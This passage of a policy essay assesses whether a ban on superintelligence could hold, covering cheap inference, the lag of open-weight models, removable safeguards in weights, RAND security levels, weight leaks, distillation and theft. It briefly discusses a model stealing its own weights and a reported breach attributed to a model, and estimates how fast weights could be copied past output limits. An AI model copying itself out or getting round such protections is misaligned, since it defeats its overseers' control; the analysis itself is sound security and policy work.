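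The cost of running research copies is unlikely to stay a barrier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a GPQA Diamond question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

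At the 13-fold rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. But these are prices, which partly reflect what companies choose to charge. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers briefly collect a premium for a new capability, and a reader objected that investors may be subsidising AI services. Much of the fall also comes from switching to newer, more efficient models. The owner of an old set of weights benefits from better software for running them, but benefits from the newer models only if someone publishes those too. The figures also cover only inference, so they don't show that the cost of training falls 13-fold each year.

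Cheap copies of a model would not help much if they could not come up with good research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human-made method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, is the sort of advance that someone with copied weights would want. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys about four days on 16 H100s. A lack of chips was therefore not the obvious obstacle, and a small group could have afforded the same attempt.

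Models show the same weakness on other tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did far better where software could check the answer, as it can when the task is to improve a model's score on a fixed test. Software can't check a decision about which line of research might lead to superintelligence. This weakness may not last, and a precursor model would by definition be much more capable than the public models tested.

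If a future model has good ideas, chips become the limit for any idea that needs a large experiment. An s1-sized experiment takes 26 minutes on 16 H100s, so a small group could run nearly 400 a week, but it could not finish one experiment of Composer's size in a decade. Small trials help to plan a large run but cannot replace it. Before applying its recipe to Kimi K2.5, Cursor tried it on a 30-billion-parameter model with three different amounts of continued pre-training, and found that the better a version predicted code, the more it later gained from reinforcement learning.

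A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that the pace of research is proportional to

√(amount of thinking × experimental compute).

A group with 16 chips has 1/6,250 of the compute of a laboratory with 100,000. To keep up, it would need 6,250 times as much thinking as the laboratory, but its AI researchers have to run on the same 16 chips. If it has 1/6,250 of both the compute and the thinking, it works at 1/6,250 of the pace, and no plausible ban would last long enough for it to succeed alone. A thousand such groups that shared their results would have 16,000 chips and move at about a sixth of the laboratory's pace.

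The equal weighting is an assumption. Small groups are far more dangerous than it implies if good ideas can replace most experiments, and less dangerous if experiments have no substitute. Neither the Anthropic assessment nor the test by Owen and Bye settles which is right, because nobody has yet tested what a model that is excellent at research can achieve with very few chips. On present evidence, a lone group with copied weights seems unlikely to get far. A large hidden cluster, or a community that openly trades improvements to the same weights, is a more serious threat to a ban.

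### Safeguards built into the weights

Developers could try to release weights that are hard to improve in dangerous ways. Since a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, one approach is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. An attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

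The method works best on whole fields of science and engineering. It is much less effective against general tendencies, such as toxicity, or against narrow topics within a field. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work at all where dangerous and useful skills overlap, as in hacking and computer security.

That problem is severe for AI research. A developer could delete machine learning papers from the training data, but the research requires programming, mathematics and careful reasoning, the skills most customers want from a model. Someone who obtained the weights could also restore the missing papers by fine-tuning the model on them or including them in the prompt. Filtering can keep knowledge of how to grow a virus out of a model without making it much worse at anything else, but there is no comparable body of knowledge whose removal would keep a model from becoming generally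 more capable.

Anthropic and AE Studio are studying modular models, which have a similar aim. The developer tries to confine knowledge of a dangerous field to one part of the network during training, and can then remove that part before release. This might be more precise than filtering, and it would let the developer keep a full version for trusted users. But like filtering, it requires the developer to name the field in advance, and a developer could not remove general intelligence and still have a useful model.

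Tamper-resistant training instead tries to make the weights hard to alter. At best, Casper and colleagues write, this can "make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". That may deter an amateur who wants a recipe for a weapon, but it is less useful against a patient group with a small cluster. If tamper resistance made the s1 training take a thousand times as much compute, it would still take only about 18 days on 16 H100s at the speed assumed above. A model that resisted all further training would also be much less useful as an open model, since companies and researchers download open weights to adapt them. Even then, the holder could still give it better tools or let it run longer on each problem.

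Theft bypasses some of these safeguards. A company that removes a module before publishing a model will probably keep the complete version on its servers for trusted customers and researchers, and a thief would look for that copy.

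## How soon near-frontier capability becomes public

There is no need to steal a model if another company is about to publish one that is just as good. The open-model lag is the time until such a model is published, and estimates from late 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten. A government in a hurry might pass a law within ten months, but it is very unlikely to do so within two.

### Measuring the lag

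The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open model on some date and count how much earlier a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 index points, for the period since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

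Epoch made the 2026 comparison for each day and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it also recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

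Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete.

Lags measured on the day of a release tend to be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index and found that when their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind on 4 November. But the lag grows every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

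In *Prediction* in June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one index and found that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

The estimated lag is a little longer for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks and had models attack simulated company networks. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On a network attack that would take an expert some 20 hours, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. For models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI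 is less confident in the network result because it tested few networks. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with a closed Anthropic model from June and concluded that the lag had stayed about the same.

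### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag between open and closed models by half a year. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro roughly matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose its tests before seeing any results and included some unpublished ones that outside developers could not have prepared for. It found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions are public, V4-Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models translate code from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

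The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. Developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, sometimes without meaning to. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low.

Private benchmarks are biased the other way, toward making open models look further behind. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4-Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, so its estimate of an eight-month lag is hard to dismiss.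 But V4-Pro may not have been the best open model for long. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Benchmarks may also miss some of what makes a model useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on a combined measure built by SemiAnalysis, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. The longer estimates from private tests are probably the better guide for a ban on superintelligence, because a superintelligence must by definition be good at nearly everything.

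All of these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use, but companies often have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to SemiAnalysis. For Anthropic's Mythos, SemiAnalysis assumes that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. With a 114-day delay, a lag of four months from a closed model's release would be a lag of nearly eight months from the end of its training. Open developers have private models too, but they tend to release the weights soon after announcing a model. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released the weights 11 days later.

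### From index points to months

A gap in capability can stay the same while the lag in months changes a great deal. The conversion is

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Epoch AI reports that its frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An 8-point gap is 16 months at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one, which is close to the six months Epoch gets with its stricter rule.

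Progress may now be faster still. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is a gain of nearly 15 points in 200 days, or about 27 a year, and at that rate 8 points takes only three and a half months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch adjusts old scores as new results come in. Still, faster progress could make open models appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even if they got no closer in capability.

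Conversely, a four-month lag is a gap of 2 points at the slow rate and 9 points at the fast one. Governments care about the lag in months because that is how long they have to act, but someone who wants to push a downloaded model over the threshold has to close the gap in points.

### The strongest open models and the hardware they need

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) reports that until mid-October 2026, Chinese companies had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes GLM-5.3 as small for a model so close to the leading American ones. DeepSeek has followed V4 with V4.1 Flash. Alibaba publishes the weights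 of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of Alibaba's stronger models in the spring, as available only through an API.

American companies have recently become more active in releasing open models. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Raschka ranks Ergo as the best American open model, about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Its files take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A fast system has to keep all the weights in memory, even though it uses only some of them at a time. The table assumes 4 bits per parameter for every model except DeepSeek's, for which it gives the actual file size.

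| Open model | Parameters (total / active) | Size of weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 893 GB | 12 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | 550 GB | 7 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion / 42 billion | 410 GB | 6 |

These are minimums, since a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A comfortable setup for K3.1 Pro might have 24 H100s. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1,150 a day, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for a small company or a well-funded criminal group. Retraining every weight would take far more memory, about 45 terabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, or 560 H100s.

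K3.1 Pro is also slightly too big for the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that MIRI's amended treaty would leave unregistered. Storing each parameter in 3 bits would shrink the model to 1,050 gigabytes, small enough to fit, but would probably make it somewhat worse.

Smaller models also tend to catch up with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If this continues, most people will lack the hardware to run a frontier model when it is released, but they will soon be able to run a smaller model that is equally capable.

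### A ban that takes months to bind

Suppose that a leading laboratory crosses the superintelligence threshold on 1 January 2028 (a date chosen only to make the arithmetic easy) and that this triggers a ban. Suppose too that until the ban takes effect, closed laboratories keep improving their models and open developers keep following with the same lag. The table gives the date when the best closed models were as capable as the best public weights.

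| When the law binds | Public weights match the frontier of (4-month lag) | Public weights match the frontier of (10-month lag) |
|---|---|---|
| At once, 1 January 2028 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| After six months, 1 July 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2027 |
| After twelve months, 1 January 2029 | 1 September 2028 | 1 March 2028 |

Any date in the table after 1 January 2028 means that superintelligence itself is already public. With a four-month lag, it becomes public on 1 May 2028, two months before the faster of the two delayed laws takes effect. With a ten-month lag, it becomes public on 1 November, after the six-month law takes effect but before the twelve-month law does.

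Precursor models, defined here as any model within six months of the threshold, become public sooner. Closed laboratories have the first ones by 1 July 2027. With a four-month lag, equivalent models are public on 1 November 2027, before anything has triggered the ban. With a ten-month lag, they are public on 1 May 2028, two months before a law that takes six months would be in force. Of the six cases in the table, only an immediate ban combined with a ten-month lag keeps precursor weights from becoming public. The six-month window is arbitrary, and a narrower one would give governments more time.

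Laboratories could improve these odds by reporting new models as soon as training ends. If the trigger came then, the company normally waited 114 days before release, and public equivalents followed four months after release, superintelligence would become public on 23 August 2028. A law that took six months would be in place more than seven weeks before that date. But equivalents of the first precursors would be public by 23 February 2028, more than four months before the law.

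The leaders might also stop voluntarily on the day of the trigger. Developers of public models would then have no model beyond the threshold to copy, but they could still reach the threshold, perhaps more slowly.

### What could break the pattern

Open developers might stop publishing their models' weights. Meta unveiled two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, a few days before it published Muse Spark Open, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best work behind an API. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A company that believed it had a precursor to superintelligence might wait much longer.

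The effect of one company's restraint depends on who publishes the next best open model. If every Chinese developer had stopped before K3.1 Pro and its rivals came out, the best open model on 3 December would have been Ergo, and the gap to the frontier would have been 177 days instead of 93 by Raschka's measure. Assuming that Amazon did not rely on Chinese work to build Ergo, this would have gained governments less than three months.

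A sudden jump at the frontier could have a larger effect. SemiAnalysis finds that the gap between closed and open models widens and narrows in cycles, as a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance and others then work out how it was done. After the release of o1, open models took about eight and a half months to close the initial gap.

Hacking provides a more recent test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimated lag did not predict whether open models would match them, and at first open models did not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July the best closed models could run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 exploit-building tasks, while Kimi K3 could do so in none.

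By late September, about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but Epoch AI separately found that the model could turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Open models therefore seem to have trailed this jump in capability by months, much as they trailed earlier advances.

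If AI did most of the research behind a jump in capability, rivals might find it harder to follow, because they would need enough chips to run their own automated researchers as well as knowledge of the method. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the strongest open developers are. After such a jump, the lag could grow well beyond ten months, and the public models available on the day of the trigger could be far below the threshold. Cutting followers off from distillation would widen the gap further. So far there is little sign that the lag is growing. Despite the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release in November 2026 than Kimi K3 had been in July.

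## Whether unreleased weights can be protected from theft and copying

A ban on publishing the strongest weights would not stop anyone from stealing them, and it would make theft more rewarding. Going by the figures for Anthropic's Mythos, someone who copied the weights when training ended would have had them almost eight months before the public could expect an equivalent. Under a threshold ban, developers' servers would hold the files that anyone planning to break the ban would most want.

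### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well companies guard their weights use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, an American policy institute, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, and the experts judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

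| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
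| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A leading state can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. The weights of a model one step from superintelligence would surely justify one of that handful, so SL5 is the relevant level for a ban. RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels, where it says a system should "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for. At SL5, someone could only plausibly claim that the system would stop them.

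In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". Companies could not buy some of the equipment they would need, and they would probably need help from national security agencies. Models that serve the public were the hardest to protect, because customers have to reach them over the internet. A model that only the developer's researchers use can sit on an isolated network.

The experts agreed about the basic security levels but much less about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels are therefore averages of divided opinion, and a company that met all of SL5 could still have its weights stolen.

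### What companies protect against now

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that frontier companies had reached roughly SL3 by mid-2026. That should keep out criminal gangs and most dishonest employees, but not a determined state. The rating may hide some gaps. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of an industry project on SL5 said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, though this would probably end. RAND rules out the practice at SL2 and above, because a thief who finds one badly protected copy can avoid the security around the others.

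Companies describe their security plans in frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Twelve developers had such a framework in 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard that May. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that the company described itself as highly protected against most attackers, including "organized cybercrime groups" and "corporate espionage teams". The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

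Google DeepMind's framework ties security more directly to AI research. It recommends about SL4 for a model that can do AI research with essentially no human involvement, and about SL3 for a slightly less capable one. The more capable model would be a strong candidate for a precursor, but SL4 is not meant to stop a state operation given top priority. DeepMind also stresses that these levels are only recommendations.

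RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, criticized such plans in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), noting that DeepMind called for only SL2 for a model that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo wrote that if American security came to depend on keeping AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do so.

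Nevo blames weak security more on incentives than on carelessness. A company pays the full cost of better security, but most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Strict security also slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it alone may lose ground to competitors. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded developer should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would pressure it to hurry. It describes SL3 as appropriate for current models.

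A thief needs to steal from only one laboratory near the frontier, so the weakest laboratory's security matters more than the average. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety as a whole rather than security alone, and DeepSeek and Mistral already publish many of their weights. But if companies like these had to keep their best models private, they would need to protect the kind of weights they used to publish.

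### Building for the fifth level

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose advisers include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work and knowledge well ahead of anything public. It is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. Such a laboratory would earn less from selling access to its model and more from using it internally, which would make isolation easier to afford.

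Under the draft standard, the laboratory would do all development on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside that network that run only approved, signed code. Nobody could enter the secure areas alone. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other measure failed, because a model's weights are far larger than its answers.

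Suppose the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, like Kimi K3 compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second. The researchers could still receive about 2,500 tokens of text every second, at four bytes each. Someone sending the weights out through the same connection would need

1.4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes a second = 1.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4.4 years.

An output limit works less well for the laboratory the Task Force has in mind. Ten thousand AI researchers that each wrote 50 tokens a second would need a limit 200 times higher, and the time needed to copy out the weights would fall from 4.4 years to eight days. The thief would still have to get the data off the wider isolated network. A public service that generated 100 billion tokens a day would have no isolated network around it, and its normal traffic would equal the size of the weights every three and a half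 days. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, which some considered very useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Other parts of the standard are further from being ready. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even from the computer they are plugged into, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on that computer's processor for protection. Commercial chipmakers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, and new security features take years to design into a chip. Each enclave must fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The Task Force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

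The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. Even if the project stays on schedule, SL5 may not be available before the models that need it, and a company that waits for a clear warning before activating it could be exposed for up to six more months.

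Governments would probably have to pay for much of this protection. Nevo found no existing facility that could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and proposed that the American government build one for tens of billions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the powers SL5 requires, and that each extra layer of protection costs a company much more than the last. In 2026 advocates were still asking for first steps. For example, IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small pilot to test whether companies can run a model under advanced security measures, and at what cost.

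A model could also steal its own weights by copying itself out, without help from outsiders or dishonest employees. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as another kind of insider, but their draft leaves specific defences against it for later. The Hugging Face breach, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), made this possibility harder to dismiss.

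Protecting the weights also does not protect the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a valuable research idea, unlike a set of weights, can leak from a company in a short conversation. Under a ban, such a leak would most help people who already held precursor weights and lacked only the method for the last step.

### Known leaks and thefts

No theft of a leading closed model's weights was publicly known at the start of December 2026. The two best-known leaks both began with people a developer had given access to.

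In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly through AI communities, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this had little effect. RAND considers LLaMA one of the most capable models of its time and the leak irreversible.

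In January 2024 a strong and unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked in compressed form. Mistral had built the model by further training Meta's open Llama 2. RAND treats the incident as only arguably a second leak of a leading model.

Both sets of files had already left the developer's servers, so these cases show the danger of sharing weights with partners but reveal little about whether a spy can break into a guarded data centre. If a threshold ban allowed developers to share precursor weights with approved researchers or large customers, the ban would depend on the security of every recipient.

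Later incidents have involved other kinds of loss. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 hack in which an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and learned about its technology. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited set of partners. The group could apparently use the model but did not get its weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that draft announcements of Mythos had become public a few weeks earlier. Mistral lost source code in May, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that code on sale in September looked much like the material from May.

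The closest recent case to a theft of weights is at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. In November 2026 it told customers about its second breach in weeks (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). It then widened its disclosure to cover datasets and model weights (Cedar News, *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten*, 2026). Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, so the weights at risk were probably versions that customers had adapted. The loss could be serious for those customers, but it would add little to what anyone can already download.

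The absence of a known frontier theft is good evidence that nobody has dumped such weights on the internet, because thousands of people would have noticed. It is poor evidence about states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone put the chance that a state had stolen frontier weights at 20%, and thought the public would hear of only one such theft in ten. After hearing of none, the estimate should be

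(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The inputs are invented, but with any similar figures the silence barely changes the estimate.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation does not require access to the weights. Besides training on a stronger model's answers, a follower can use that model to invent training tasks or to grade its own weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The follower still needs a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it.

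Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

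Post-training needs far less data than pre-training. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 were enough to make an open model a strong reasoner, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could be useful. For pre-training, sixteen million exchanges would be a small dataset. At 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 80 billion tokens, about 0.24% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

The American government soon made the same accusation. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that foreign groups were using tens of thousands of accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese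 companies, including Alibaba, and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

Whether this amounts to misappropriation is disputed. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the evasion of its ban on users in China. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies also treat the technique itself as legitimate. The companies that signed July's open-weights letter warned policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, and recommended targeted legal and commercial measures against the latter. Amodei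 agreed with that remedy. Elly Rostoum of CEPA objects that Washington recast Moonshot's technical achievement with Kimi K3 as theft, and argues that Chinese researchers are clearly talented, whatever part distillation played.

Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that they would look more effective without distillation, so it has an interest in attributing the companies' progress to distillation. Outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. Even if the companies made millions of distillation requests, they could also have done excellent research of their own, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed to their progress.

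For a ban on superintelligence, how good the copy is matters more than its legal label. Amodei wrote on behalf of Anthropic in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with or past it. This fits small experiments in which a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning scored slightly below the stronger model. It also fits most estimates of how far open models lag, though their developers might be only months behind for reasons other than distillation.

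The limit applies only to distillation by itself. A developer that catches up this way can continue with reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and nothing in principle stops it from passing the model it copied. So even if precursor weights were perfectly protected, similar models would still spread if the public could query the original and one of the followers was willing to publish its weights. Anthropic is trying to detect suspicious request patterns, check who its customers are and make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Keeping a precursor for internal use would block distillation by outsiders more reliably, but the developer would give up the income from selling access.

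### A secret copy and a public one

A state that steals precursor weights has good reason to keep them to itself, since sharing them would give away its advantage. The theft would then add only one holder, but that holder might have 100,000 chips, skilled researchers and no need to hide from its own police. Groups among the public would mostly have small clusters, and by the rough formula for research pace, each would progress thousands of times slower than such a state.

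Whether theft by a state or a public leak is worse for a ban depends mainly on how much computation the last step to superintelligence takes. If it takes a huge training run, the state is nearly the only holder of the weights that can attempt it, and a public leak adds little danger at first. If a clever fine-tune is enough, a leak creates thousands of potential violators, and one more state with the weights hardly matters. A public leak also becomes more dangerous as methods improve.

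After a public leak, governments would know which model had leaked and could test it, lower the limits on training and search for the hardware that runs it. After a secret theft, the developer might still believe it held the only copy. But if the thief's country had joined a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would already be watching its large data centres, so it would need a hidden one to make much use of the weights. If the thief were a country outside the treaty, other governments might not know they had any reason to use sanctions or force against it.

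Stolen weights can also leak further. Criminals might publish them, and a state that stole them might fail to protect its own copy. RAND's examples of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches include American intelligence agencies, which have lost some of their own hacking tools.

Present security is better suited to preventing leaks than to stopping states from stealing weights. The people most likely to publish stolen weights are criminals, activists and disgruntled employees, and SL3 is meant to stop most of them. The attackers it does not stop are mainly intelligence services, which also have access to the most computing power.

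## Whether governments can control the release of weights

A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and no government can undo it, so a law meant to keep precursor weights off the internet has to apply before the upload. In early December 2026, neither American federal law nor European law required developers to get permission before publishing weights. China had proposed a licence that some models might need. American officials had shown in June that they could shut off a closed model within hours, which is a different power from blocking a release but might be adapted for that purpose.

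### A control that exempted published weights

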